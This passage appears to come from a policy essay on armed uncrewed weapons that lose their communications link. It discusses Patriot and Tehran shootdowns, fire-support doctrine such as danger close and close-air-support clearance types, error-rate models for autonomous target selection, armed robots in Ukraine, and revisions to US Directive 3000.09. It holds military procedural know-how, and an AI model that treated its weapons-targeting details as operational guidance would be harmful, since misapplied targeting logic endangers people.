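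The crew's link to their launcher worked, so they could still fire despite their weak connection to headquarters. But the weak connection left them with less information when they decided to fire. The problem would be worse with an uncrewed gun allowed to fire in self-defence, because jamming would cut it off from both its operator and information about the wider situation.

Less is publicly known about the American F/A-18 shot down on 2 April. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that the published summary did not explain the misidentification. These accounts do not show that missing communications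 played a part. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. Bode and Watts date this to 25 March and write that the pilot had been warned that the battery's radar was targeting him. If so, he too believed he was acting in self-defence.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed all three cases and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. But the panel also found that the air-defence network did not share information nearly as well as people assumed. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

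The panel thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies crowded with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the batteries engaged. Suppose that software recognises every real missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. The real Patriots did far better than that, but the example shows why a self-defence rule that works during a missile barrage can be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

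The panel recommended more operator involvement and control. Bode and Watts recount that commanders had already tried a blunter remedy, new rules that required a Patriot crew to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a request. The rules also made the battery's ability to defend anyone depend on the same connection that had been weak.

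### An airliner over Tehran

Bode and Watts examine a case in which the lost connection mattered more directly. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 short-range missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. According to Iranian officials, the air-defence network was on its highest alert and had repeatedly warned of incoming cruise missiles. The crew asked their superiors for permission to fire but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. They had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw.

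This account comes from officials with a strong interest in blaming bad luck and a few soldiers. If it is broadly right, a rule that required contact before firing would have saved the airliner. A general self-defence rule might not have, because the crew believed a missile was coming. The case also counts against the view that a person on the spot is always the safer choice. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because the software should have been able to tell an airliner from a cruise missile by how differently they fly.

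Two researchers, then at the universities of Southern Denmark and Hertfordshire, catalogued automated functions in 28 air-defence systems used by at least 60 states. They also studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that automation has left operators with a small but "impossibly complex" role, since they must judge within seconds whether to overrule a machine whose reasoning they cannot see. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's recommendations.

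Their evidence shows convincingly how supervision can fail, but not how often. They chose some systems because of past accidents, took technical details largely from manufacturers, defence ministries and the press, and did not count the engagements that went well. They also argue that each defensive system that gains acceptance lowers the standard of human control that governments regard as normal. This claim is harder to prove, but it is consistent with the fact that both the British government and Stop Killer Robots have treated Phalanx as unproblematic.

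A weapon that has lost its link fails at least two of the three conditions, because its operator can no longer understand the situation or query the machine.

### A machine that can afford to wait

Soldiers sometimes shoot too early because waiting may get them killed. An uncrewed machine has no life aboard to protect, so it could let an enemy fire first. Scharre makes this point. A speaker at the ICRC meeting made a similar one about the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had a split second to tell fighters from civilians. The speaker said a machine could wait longer for signs that a person was a legitimate target.

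A commander who has lost contact with a robot should normally prefer losing it to having it shoot at someone who may be harmless. If a man walks towards the robot with something in his hands, wrongly holding fire loses the army a robot it can replace, while wrongly shooting could kill a farmer.

The argument is weaker when the threat is a munition. An explosive drone does not fire a warning shot, and its first hit may destroy the machine. Shooting at the drone also kills nobody inside it, so a lone machine has less reason to wait. A sensible default would let such a machine fire at incoming munitions and drones without a command, but never at people.

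Even that limited permission has risks. Both armies in Ukraine fly similar small quadcopters, and a jammed robot that shoots at everything flying towards it may hit a relay drone that its own side has sent to restore the link. Ordinary machine-gun bullets that miss can also kill people well over a kilometre away, because they don't self-destruct as the C-RAM gun's shells do.

Capture is a different problem because the enemy may never fire. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Iranian ships seized American sail drones twice within a week in 2022, first one in the Persian Gulf and then two in the Red Sea. Iran returned them after US warships arrived, but the two from the Red Sea were missing their cameras. A machine that fires only after being fired on would not have resisted any of these three seizures.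 All these craft were unarmed. Capturing an armed boat would give the enemy more, including its weapons, its codes and perhaps the software that selects its targets.

Lethal self-defence is still a poor answer to capture. A rule against firing at anyone without a command also protects people who tow a boat away. In peacetime, killing a boarding party to save a replaceable boat could start a much larger fight. Designers could instead have the machine move away, sound an alarm, erase its data or disable its weapons when somebody interferes with it while the link is down. Some of these responses sacrifice the machine or part of its equipment, which is usually acceptable if the machine carries nobody and protects nobody.

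### When soldiers depend on the machine

Holding fire risks lives as well as the machine if people depend on the machine's fire for protection. Suppose the remote gun beside the trench protects ten soldiers from drones. Nobody is aboard the gun, but if it holds fire and a drone destroys it, the next drone will attack the soldiers.

A gun that defends only itself may not do much to protect the soldiers near it. Trophy, an Israeli system for armoured vehicles, uses radar to track an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and works out whether it will hit. If so, it fires small metal balls at the grenade. This task is narrow and fairly predictable because a munition will either hit the vehicle or miss it. Soldiers spread along 50 metres of trench are harder to cover, because the gun would have to engage drones that pass close to them and, in some directions, fire over their heads.

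Letting the soldiers decide solves part of this problem. They could have a switch on a short cable and turn on automatic fire against drones when they hear one coming. They would turn it off before climbing out of the trench or when their own drone returned. The remote gun would then work much like a small Phalanx, supervised by someone nearby whose life depends on it. The soldiers would need training in what the gun mistakes for a threat, and their commander would have to decide in advance which of them may switch it on. A soldier would also have to stay close to the switch, which is realistic in a trench but much less so when the soldiers leave the trench to attack.

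## Fire support when the link is down

Soldiers who climb out of a trench to attack leave any cable or switch behind and depend on guns that somebody else controls. Armies have had this problem since artillery moved out of sight of its targets. In the First World War, shellfire often cut the telephone lines soon after an assault began, so gunners worked to a timetable. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, British guns shifted their fire on schedule from the German front trench to targets further back. Where machine guns or uncut wire held up the infantry, the barrage still moved forward, and the men in no man's land had almost no way to call it back.

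Armies still use timetables, signal flares and boundaries on a map for times when nobody can contact the gun crews. Some of these methods could also work for a remotely operated weapon, but several need a person at the gun.

### From the observer to the gun

Infantry ask for artillery or mortar fire through a procedure known as the call for fire, which divides the work among people who usually cannot see one another. An older US Army manual that the US Marine Corps distributes describes the observer as the "eyes" of the system and the fire direction centre as its "brain".

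The observer, often a soldier who moves with the infantry, finds the target and requests fire by radio. He says who is calling and what kind of mission he wants. He then gives the target's location, as a map reference or as a distance and direction from a point that he and the gunners both know. He describes the target's size and type, what it is doing and how well protected it is. He also warns the gunners if friendly troops are close.

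The headquarters responsible for that ground must then clear the fire, which means checking whether any of its own units, protected buildings or aircraft are in the way. Meanwhile, the fire direction centre works out how the guns must aim and sends the commands to their crews. When the guns fire, the observer hears "shot" on the radio, and about five seconds before the shells land he hears "splash", so he knows when to look. He corrects the aim until the shells fall in the right place and then asks for the full bombardment.

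In a fire support chain, an observer selects the target, a headquarters authorises the attack and a crew fires the gun. A howitzer crew that loses its radio is therefore in much the same position as a robotic gun whose link is jammed, because the crew has a loaded, working weapon but does not know what to shoot at. Putting people at the gun solves the problem only if they can see the battle from there.

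An observer can also decide how much a mission depends on the radio. If he says "at my command", the crew load, aim and wait for his word, so they don't fire if the link breaks. If he asks for "time on target", the shells land at a set moment and the crew need no further word from him. He can even report that he won't be able to see the shells land. Gunners have thus long had both a hold-fire default and a form of advance authorisation, and they choose between them for each mission.

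### Fire close to friendly troops

A request for fire is more dangerous to carry out the closer the enemy is to the soldiers asking for help. US gunners traditionally treat mortar or artillery fire as "danger close" if friendly troops are within 600 metres of the target. The observer then has to say so, and he moves the fire towards the target, normally in steps of no more than 100 metres, so that one bad correction does not drop shells on his own side.

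Those steps require the observer and the gunners to talk to each other. A shell fired from 15 kilometres away is in the air for roughly 45 seconds, long enough for a soldier jogging at three metres a second to cover 135 metres. The observer allows for this because he knows which way his platoon is going and when it plans to stop. If it moves sooner than he expected, he can call "check firing" to stop the guns. Gunners who have lost contact with him know only where the platoon was when he last spoke. An error of 135 metres matters little if the nearest friendly soldier is two kilometres from the target, but it uses up nearly all the margin if he is 150 metres away.

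A direct-fire weapon such as the gun vehicle in the invented trench assault has an advantage here, because its bullets arrive in about a second and its camera may show the ground it is shooting at. But it fires past the soldiers it supports at a flat angle, so fire that is off by a few metres can hit them in the back.

### Fire that waits for a clock, a flare or a line on the map

An infantry leader plans much of the shooting before the attack starts. *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, an older US Army manual, tells him to plan when firing begins, how long and how fast it continues, and when it stops. It also tells him to plan scheduled and on-call fires.

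Scheduled fires start at a set time, so they need no radio. On-call fires are planned for places where the enemy is likely to appear, such as a crossroads or the edge of a wood. The gun crews already have the location and may have worked out how to aim, which saves time, but somebody still has to request the fire. The location was chosen because an enemy might appear there, and the crews rely on the observer who requests fire to have seen one.

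Final protective fires are a defending unit's last resort. The commander chooses a strip of ground just in front of his position. When the enemy is about to break in, mortars or artillery shell the strip continuously while machine-gunners fire along fixed lines. Crews usually keep the mortars or artillery aimed at the strip when they have no other targets. Radios and telephones tend to fail during such an assault, so units commonly agree on a visible signal as well, such as a flare of a certain colour. Nobody picks out individual attackers, but the defenders know that none of their own people should be on the strip, and a commander who can see the assault decides when to send up the flare.

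Armies also agree on areas where fire needs less coordination. In a free-fire area, any weapon may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. A no-fire area, by contrast, forbids fire except with that headquarters' approval or to protect a unit under attack from inside the area. A fire support coordination line usually lies well ahead of the troops. Anyone attacking beyond it is supposed to coordinate with the ground commander, but US doctrine says that in exceptional circumstances a failure to get through does not rule out the attack. It adds that attacking without coordination raises the risk of hitting friendly forces. This is about as close as ordinary fire support comes to a general permission to fire when the link is down, and it applies far from most friendly infantry.

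None of these boundaries determines what counts as a target. A gunner firing into a free-fire area must still have good reason to think he is attacking an enemy, and the law of armed conflict still protects any civilians inside it.

### An aircrew that hasn't been cleared

Close air support means air attacks on enemies near friendly troops. A joint terminal attack controller, a specially certified service member who moves with the ground unit and talks to the pilots, usually controls these attacks. US doctrine has three types of control. Under Type 1, the controller must see both the aircraft and the target before saying "cleared hot". A U.S. Marine Corps training text lists situations where Type 1 is the best choice, for example when troops are in contact with the enemy or when there is a lack of confidence in a particular kind of aircraft. Under Type 2, the controller clears each attack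 without having to see both. Under Type 3, the controller says "cleared to engage", and the crew may then make several attacks within limits such as an area, a time and a set of targets. The controller listens in and can call a halt.

An aircrew that loses its radio before hearing either phrase has no permission to release a weapon. It can try another frequency or ask another aircraft to pass the message on, and if that fails it returns with its bombs. The rule applies even when the pilot, a trained officer, can see the enemy, since he may not be able to see where all the friendly troops are.

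In the 1990s, United States joint doctrine was more permissive than it is now. It included an exception called "reasonable assurance", under which commanders could write guidelines that let aircrews continue an attack when jamming or low flying kept the final clearance from reaching them. The exception was meant only for unusual conditions. The three types of control later replaced it. Type 3 keeps part of the idea, but aircrews must now receive permission before they lose contact.

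Permission to fire given in advance can still be based on wrong information. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in March 2003, a fast advance and scattered fighting led to communication breakdowns between Marine units, ground forces and aircraft, and an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit by mistake (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). The US investigation found that a Marine controller had given the aircraft a Type 3 clearance for an area that, as far as he knew, contained no Marines. A company had already reached that area. The pilots' radio worked and they stayed within the limits they had been given, but those limits were wrong because the controller had lost contact with the rest of his battalion.

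### What a gun robot could take over

A human-in-the-loop weapon that has lost its link can copy these practices only as far as people have already done the selecting.

| Practice | What people decide beforehand | What starts the fire | Could a robot do it without a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scheduled fire | place, time and number of rounds | a clock | yes, if friendly troops keep to the plan |
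| on-call fire | place and ammunition | an observer's request | only if the request can arrive some other way |
| final protective fire | a fixed strip or line | a flare or other signal | yes, if friendly troops stay off the line |
| free-fire area | the boundary | a gunner who finds an enemy | only as an autonomous weapon |
| Type 3 clearance | area, time and set of targets | an aircrew that finds an enemy | only as an autonomous weapon, unless people picked the exact targets |

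The first three rows suit a robot well. A machine gun that fires along a fixed line for two minutes does not select targets, and its operator can check the line before the battle. The robot still needs a way to receive the signal. If it used a camera to look for a green flare, the enemy could trigger it by firing one, so units would have to change the signal often, as they do now, or run a wire back to the trench. The robot also needs a way to know when to stop. A crew firing a final protective line can see that the attack has collapsed, or that their own wounded are crawling through the wire, but a robot will keep firing until its time or ammunition runs out. A short limit helps, and so does a second signal that means cease fire.

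In the last two rows, another person still chooses the target, although both cases look like advance authorisation and supporters of autonomous weapons could reasonably cite them as precedents. The Nasiriyah pilots had broad permission to fire, but they would not have fired if they had recognised the vehicles below as American. When a robot has the same permission, nobody makes that check. A commander who would happily give a pilot permission to fire for ten minutes in a certain valley may therefore have good reason to refuse it to a machine.

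Planned fire also becomes unreliable, as any advance authorisation does, because the people on the ground may have moved. Soldiers can partly compensate by following the plan more strictly when they know that a gun cannot receive messages. A platoon leader might agree that nobody will cross a certain ditch before 6.20, whatever happens. But he gives up freedom of movement to get the fire support, and soldiers under attack may not be able to keep to the agreement.

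### One hundred calls for fire

An example with invented numbers can help show how much the rival positions disagree about in practice. Suppose that infantry who rely on armed robots need fire support 100 times. In 70 cases the link works, and an operator selects the target as usual. In the other 30 the link is down. Of these, 18 involve targets that the commander planned beforehand, and 12 involve new ones, like the machine gun in the barn.

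The 18 planned targets should cause little argument, because a person chose each of them and a clock or a flare can start the fire. Even a hold-fire default allows this, since it forbids only new attacks. The positions differ only on the 12. A force that holds fire leaves all of them unanswered, while a force that protects its links tries to reduce their number. A force that lets its robots select targets by themselves answers the 12 but gets some of them wrong.

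If the software identifies the right target 90 per cent of the time, and every error leads to an attack, then on average 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 of its 12 attacks are on the wrong target and 10.8 are on the right one. At 99 per cent, the average number of wrong attacks falls to 0.12, or about one in every 830 calls for fire of all kinds. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Case | New targets during link loss | Wrong attacks at 90% | Wrong attacks at 99% |
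|---|---|---|---|
| starting case: 30 calls during link loss, 18 planned | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| better links: 10 during link loss, 6 planned | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| heavy jamming: 60 during link loss, 36 planned | 24 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| thorough planning: 30 during link loss, 27 planned | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| surprise: 30 during link loss, 6 planned | 24 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

Better links and planning reduce both the number of soldiers left without help and the number of wrong attacks, while better software reduces only the number of wrong attacks. This is an argument for spending on cables, relays and fire plans first.

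The case for on-board selection also depends on how much harm a wrong attack does compared with the harm a correct one prevents. At 90 per cent, the robots answer nine calls correctly for each wrong attack, so holding fire is the better policy if a wrong attack does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents. At 99 per cent, the threshold is 99 times. Some people would reject on-board selection at either level because they object to machines choosing human beings as targets, whatever the error rate. The model does not address that objection.

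The model ignores how much harm a wrong attack does, which could range from wasting ten bullets on an empty shed to killing a family. It also assumes the operator never makes mistakes. If people picked the wrong target in just 2 per cent of the other 88 calls, they would make about 1.8 wrong attacks, more than the software makes at 90 per cent. Soldiers can't call a robot whose link is jammed, so in the 12 cases it must detect by itself that they need help and identify whom to attack, which is harder than recognising a machine gun. An enemy who learns what the software is designed to detect can also set up false targets.

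The most serious omission is Scharre's problem of faults that every copy of the software shares. Suppose that the infantry need fire support 100 times a day, which gives 12 new targets a day during link loss. If the software is 99 per cent accurate and its errors are unrelated, three or more wrong attacks would happen on about one day in 5,000. Suppose instead that the software is perfect except under one condition, such as a new helmet cover that makes friendly soldiers look like the enemy, and that this condition arises one day in a hundred. On that day all 12 attacks are wrong. The average is still 0.12 wrong attacks a day, and the software would still score 99 per cent in a test that covered every kind of day. But commanders would see three months of faultless work and begin to rely on the software, and then it would make 12 attacks on their own side before anyone understood why. With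 the links down, they would also struggle to tell the robots to stop.

To decide whether a robot should select targets, commanders therefore need to know how the errors cluster as well as the average error rate. Tests rarely show this clustering.

### Armed robots with the infantry in Ukraine

Most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies, lay mines or bring back the wounded, but a growing number carry machine guns or explosives. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry in the assault itself. The Droid that held an intersection for 45 days in 2025 did a job that would normally occupy a machine-gun team. By 2026 RAND was discussing the capture of a Russian position by robots.

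In all three roles, people selected targets remotely, by radio or, increasingly, through Starlink. A working link also lets them stop an attack when the enemy surrenders, as in an episode from July 2025. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had sent explosive-laden robots and aerial drones against a Russian dugout in the Kharkiv region. One robot blew up at the entrance. As a second approached, the survivors held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held off, and a drone led the men to Ukrainian lines. The brigade had good reason to publicise this, but the video is consistent with its account. Without a link, a robot sent to a target chosen ten minutes earlier would have had to read the sign, or at least recognise that it mattered, to hold off.

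Much less is known about missions on which the link failed. Brigades publish their successes, and public accounts rarely include how often an armed robot lost contact or what happened to the soldiers nearby. Ukrainian crews have told reporters that a robot that loses its connection tends to stop where it is or go astray, and a stationary vehicle near the front soon attracts explosive drones. For the infantry, the effect is the same as if the robot were set to hold fire when the link fails, whether or not anyone chose that. Russia's trials of the Uran-9 in Syria did produce figures for lost control.

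The Ukrainian record suggests that remotely operated guns can give infantry useful fire, particularly from a fixed position where engineers have had time to set up the link. It also suggests that armies at war have accepted the risk of losing that fire, probably because the alternative was to send a soldier. A platoon that treats a robot as an extra gun loses little when it stops firing, but the loss becomes more serious as units come to rely on robots in place of machine-gun teams.

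### What ground controllers wanted overhead

The best-known evidence on whether soldiers would accept fire from a weapon with nobody aboard comes from a survey of Americans who direct air strikes. The survey covered remotely piloted aircraft, not autonomous ones, but its respondents were the people who would be closest to a strike that went wrong.

Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers (soldiers trained to help direct air and artillery fire) from all the services (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). They used a snowball sample, in which one respondent leads to the next. The survey experiment presented scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, ground troops, the mission and civilians, and asked each time whether the respondent would choose a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft (Schneider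 and Macdonald, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, 2016).

Respondents preferred crewed aircraft most strongly when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90 per cent chose a crewed aircraft in that case, according to the researchers' 2017 article in *Foreign Affairs*, as quoted by critics of the study. In scenarios with a high risk to both the aircrew and the ground troops, the figure was 63 per cent. Some controllers said in interviews that they would take one crewed A-10, a slow attack aircraft with a large gun, over ten remotely piloted ones. They wanted what soldiers call a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of a pilot flying low enough to share their danger. Among more than 100 respondents' comments that named an aircraft unprompted, 48 per cent favoured the A-10 and 9 per cent the F-16, a fast jet with many other duties. Respondents therefore also had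 preferences among crewed aircraft, and one told the researchers that the pilot mattered more than the machine.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They looked for experiences that might turn confidence into trust. On average, only 20 per cent of the strikes that respondents had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft. Respondents with an above-average share of such strikes were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.308). Controllers had met a crewed aircraft's crew face to face before 12 per cent of missions, and a drone's crew before 6 per cent. Support for drones was about twice as high among those who had more contact with drone crews than average, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.115).

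Drone crews and former controllers objected strongly. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) argued that most respondents had probably never worked much with armed drones and simply preferred what they knew. They compared asking respondents to choose between one A-10 and ten drones to asking a cavalryman in 1913 about horses and cars. They also pointed to one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft flew far more fire support missions, so the counts don't show which hit US troops at a higher rate, as Askonas and Howard partly acknowledge.

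The most detailed criticism is in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* by Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group that included senior pilots of Predator and Reaper drones. They noted that fires observers are not certified to control air strikes and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, who might favour such aircraft. They also compared controllers' statements with their actions. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, over 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were danger-close missions, some within 25 metres of friendly forces. At Manbij in Syria, drones fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles, about 40 per cent of all coalition air strikes there.

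These figures show that ground forces were willing to use drones very close to their own troops, but not that controllers preferred drones, since a Hellfire, with its small warhead, may have been the only suitable weapon in a crowded street. The two findings are compatible, because a controller may like having a pilot overhead and still pick the Reaper when it is the better tool. Attitudes may well have changed after 2015. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply in *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre accepted that the survey had revealed real limitations of the drones then in use but expected troops to learn to trust them.

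The critics' case for trusting the Reaper rests on the people involved, so it is weaker for a weapon that has lost its link. Anderson and colleagues stress that a controller working with a Reaper talks to a person by voice, just as with a fighter pilot, and that an automated combat aircraft would be a different matter. Askonas and Howard credit the drones' safety record partly to the extra people who can check a strike from afar. Both the conversation and the checks need the link, and when it fails, the machine is without the crew that made the Reaper trustworthy at 25 metres. The survey does not show how soldiers would rate such a machine. A later experiment, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, found that US service members' willingness to work with AI-enabled weapons depends on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This suggests that they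 would want to know what the machine may do when nobody is watching, and would not simply accept or reject it.

### Troops in unplanned trouble

The 12 new targets in the illustrative example may matter more than the other 88 combined. Commanders plan fire against the dangers they foresee. A platoon that walks into an ambush, or finds a second machine gun in a barn, is in trouble because nobody foresaw the danger, and it has minutes or less to get help. A competent enemy will also try to start jamming just before it attacks. A policy that works for every planned target but fails for unplanned ones could therefore fail when the fighting is worst and soldiers would most want an autonomous gun.

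The reply is that software is most likely to misidentify people in these conditions. In an ambush, friendly soldiers scatter to positions that aren't in any plan. Smoke and dust hide them, they fire in several directions, and some may be lying where the enemy was a minute ago. Testers will have had few chances to try the software in such conditions. A weapon that is 99 per cent accurate overall might be only 80 per cent accurate here. An average of 2.4 of the 12 attacks would then be wrong, and the platoon would be the people nearest to them. Trained pilots with a working radio made this kind of mistake at Nasiriyah.

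The reply is the more convincing of the two arguments for a gun that shoots at people among friendly infantry. It is much weaker if the unplanned threat is a tank of a model that only the enemy uses, coming down a road where no friendly vehicle could be. A commander might sensibly allow a weapon whose link is jammed to attack the tank but still forbid it to select riflemen as targets.

Some of the 12 need not be new. The barn had a clear view of the field, so a careful officer would have marked it as a likely firing position before the assault and ordered the gun vehicle to fire on the barn's upper window if a red flare went up. The barn would then have been an on-call target instead of an unforeseen one. A soldier who can see the enemy could also mark the target with a laser that the weapon is built to follow, so that a person still selects the target and no radio is needed. Aircraft already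 do this for one another. Anderson and colleagues count more than 1,500 times that Predators and Reapers used a laser to guide another aircraft's weapon onto its target.

Both methods need somebody who is able to use them. A platoon leader pinned down in an open field may be unable to lift his head long enough to aim a laser, and the man with the flare pistol may be dead. The platoon then depends on whatever other fire support it has, perhaps a mortar crew behind the next hedge who can hear the second machine gun and send a runner to locate it.

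## United States policy from 2012 to 2026

One Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, largely determines whether an American platoon could have a gun vehicle that attacks the second machine gun by itself while its link is jammed. Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a rewritten version in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The directive binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but it isn't a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire.

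Under the basic rule in both versions, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" open. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called the term flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. More specific rules cover what happens when a communications link fails, and these changed in 2023.

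### The 2012 sentence on lost communications

The 2012 directive, which the U.S. Department of Defense kept in force with only administrative changes until 2023, dealt with link loss in a single sentence. That sentence required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

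The rule made holding fire the default. A gun vehicle whose link was jammed could keep firing at the trench post its operator had picked, but it could not switch to the barn, which the operator had not picked. The word "degraded" extended the rule to a link that still carries some signals but no usable picture.

The rule set a condition for semi-autonomous weapons that went through ordinary approval, but another paragraph allowed three senior officials to approve weapons that fell outside the standard conditions. An army that wanted a robot to choose its own targets under jamming could ask them for permission.

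The 2023 directive omits the sentence. The U.S. Department of Defense instead tightened the exemption from senior review, so that a semi-autonomous weapon qualifies only if it has no mode in which it is meant to operate autonomously. A gun vehicle with a fallback mode that searches for targets when the signal drops therefore needs senior approval. The 2012 rules would have required approval from the same officials, but on different grounds.

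Little has therefore changed for deliberately designed fallbacks, but the rules now treat unintended behaviour differently. Suppose the vehicle's software suggests targets to the operator, and a programming fault makes it treat its own suggestions as approved whenever the signal drops. That design would have broken a specific rule in the 2012 text. Under the 2023 text, the vehicle is still officially semi-autonomous because its makers never meant it to select targets, and the fault comes under the general duties to test weapons and minimise failures. Testers have also lost a simple requirement that they could check by cutting the link and confirming that the weapon attacks nothing new.

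The Pentagon's January 2023 announcement, which appears in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. That is a fair description of the approval system, but the revision removed the only explicit instruction to designers about what an uncrewed weapon must not do after losing contact.

Because weapons are classified by what their makers and users intend, software settings and standing orders may be all that separates some semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that users are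 running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The 2012 sentence would have required the design itself to keep such a weapon semi-autonomous when the link went down.

### What the 2023 directive requires when a link fails

Three parts of the current text bear on link loss without making it a reason to stop firing in every case.

In 2012, the directive required a weapon to stop or request operator input only if it could not finish an engagement within the intended time. The 2023 version added limits on the geographic area and other relevant constraints. A jammed weapon must stop when it reaches these limits, but losing the link does not by itself end its authority before then. For example, if an approved autonomous weapon had permission to hunt for missile launchers in a certain valley for half an hour and lost contact after five minutes, the directive would allow it to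 continue for the other twenty-five.

The glossary also lists jamming as a cause of failure, so the duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures covers link loss. Developers have to test weapons against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures, so a trial with a perfect signal would not be enough.

The same entry limits that duty to reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. It does not require the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore does not demand that a weapon always hold fire when jammed, although this would prevent it from attacking anyone by mistake while jammed. It accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target so that the weapon can still serve its purpose.

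The directive lets officials decide how much risk is acceptable and sets no maximum error rate. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which shows that such figures were still needed in 2023. It also does not require testers to report whether errors occur singly or in clusters.

### Two approvals before a weapon reaches the troops

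Unless an autonomous weapon qualifies for an exemption, three senior officials must all approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding.

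At the development stage, the officials check the design on paper. It must allow for appropriate human judgement in how commanders plan and use the weapon, keep engagements within their limits, and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon, its training and its operating procedures work in practice as planned. By then, the developers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and must have set up monitoring for changes in the battlefield or the data that could cause failures.

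Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. The weapon needs a new review if developers substantially change its algorithms or its intended missions, operating environment or targets, or if they come to expect substantially different enemy countermeasures. A weapon that officials approved for places with occasional interference might need another review before it is used on a front with constant jamming.

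The directive makes the heads of the combatant commands, which run US operations around the world, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its permitted category without approval. A unit in the field that is losing robots to jamming must therefore get approval before loading new targeting software.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the request had to come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary responsible for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the waiver could not extend to the legal review. Since 2023 any one of the four officials involved in the two approvals may request a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review. However, a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to conduct legal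 reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The testing rules and the requirement for appropriate human judgement also remain in force. The waiver can remove the need for three senior officials to examine the results and give their approval.

The public cannot easily see how the policy works in practice. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since passed three laws requiring reports to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under these laws, the secretary of defense must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. These reports may keep lawmakers well informed, but outsiders cannot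 learn from them how many weapons officials have approved or refused.

### Which defensive weapons skip the senior review

From the start, in 2012, the Pentagon exempted some defensive weapons from senior review, because ships and bases already relied on guns like Phalanx. The exemption covered human-supervised weapons that intercepted sudden or massed attacks on occupied installations, or on ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard. These weapons were not allowed to select humans as targets.

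The 2023 directive widened this in two ways. A weapon may now form part of a networked defence, so a gun or missile launcher can stand some distance from the base or ship it protects. The Pentagon also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, even if nobody is aboard. Both exemptions apply only to materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This wording protects people less than it appears to, because a crewed boat or helicopter still counts as equipment.

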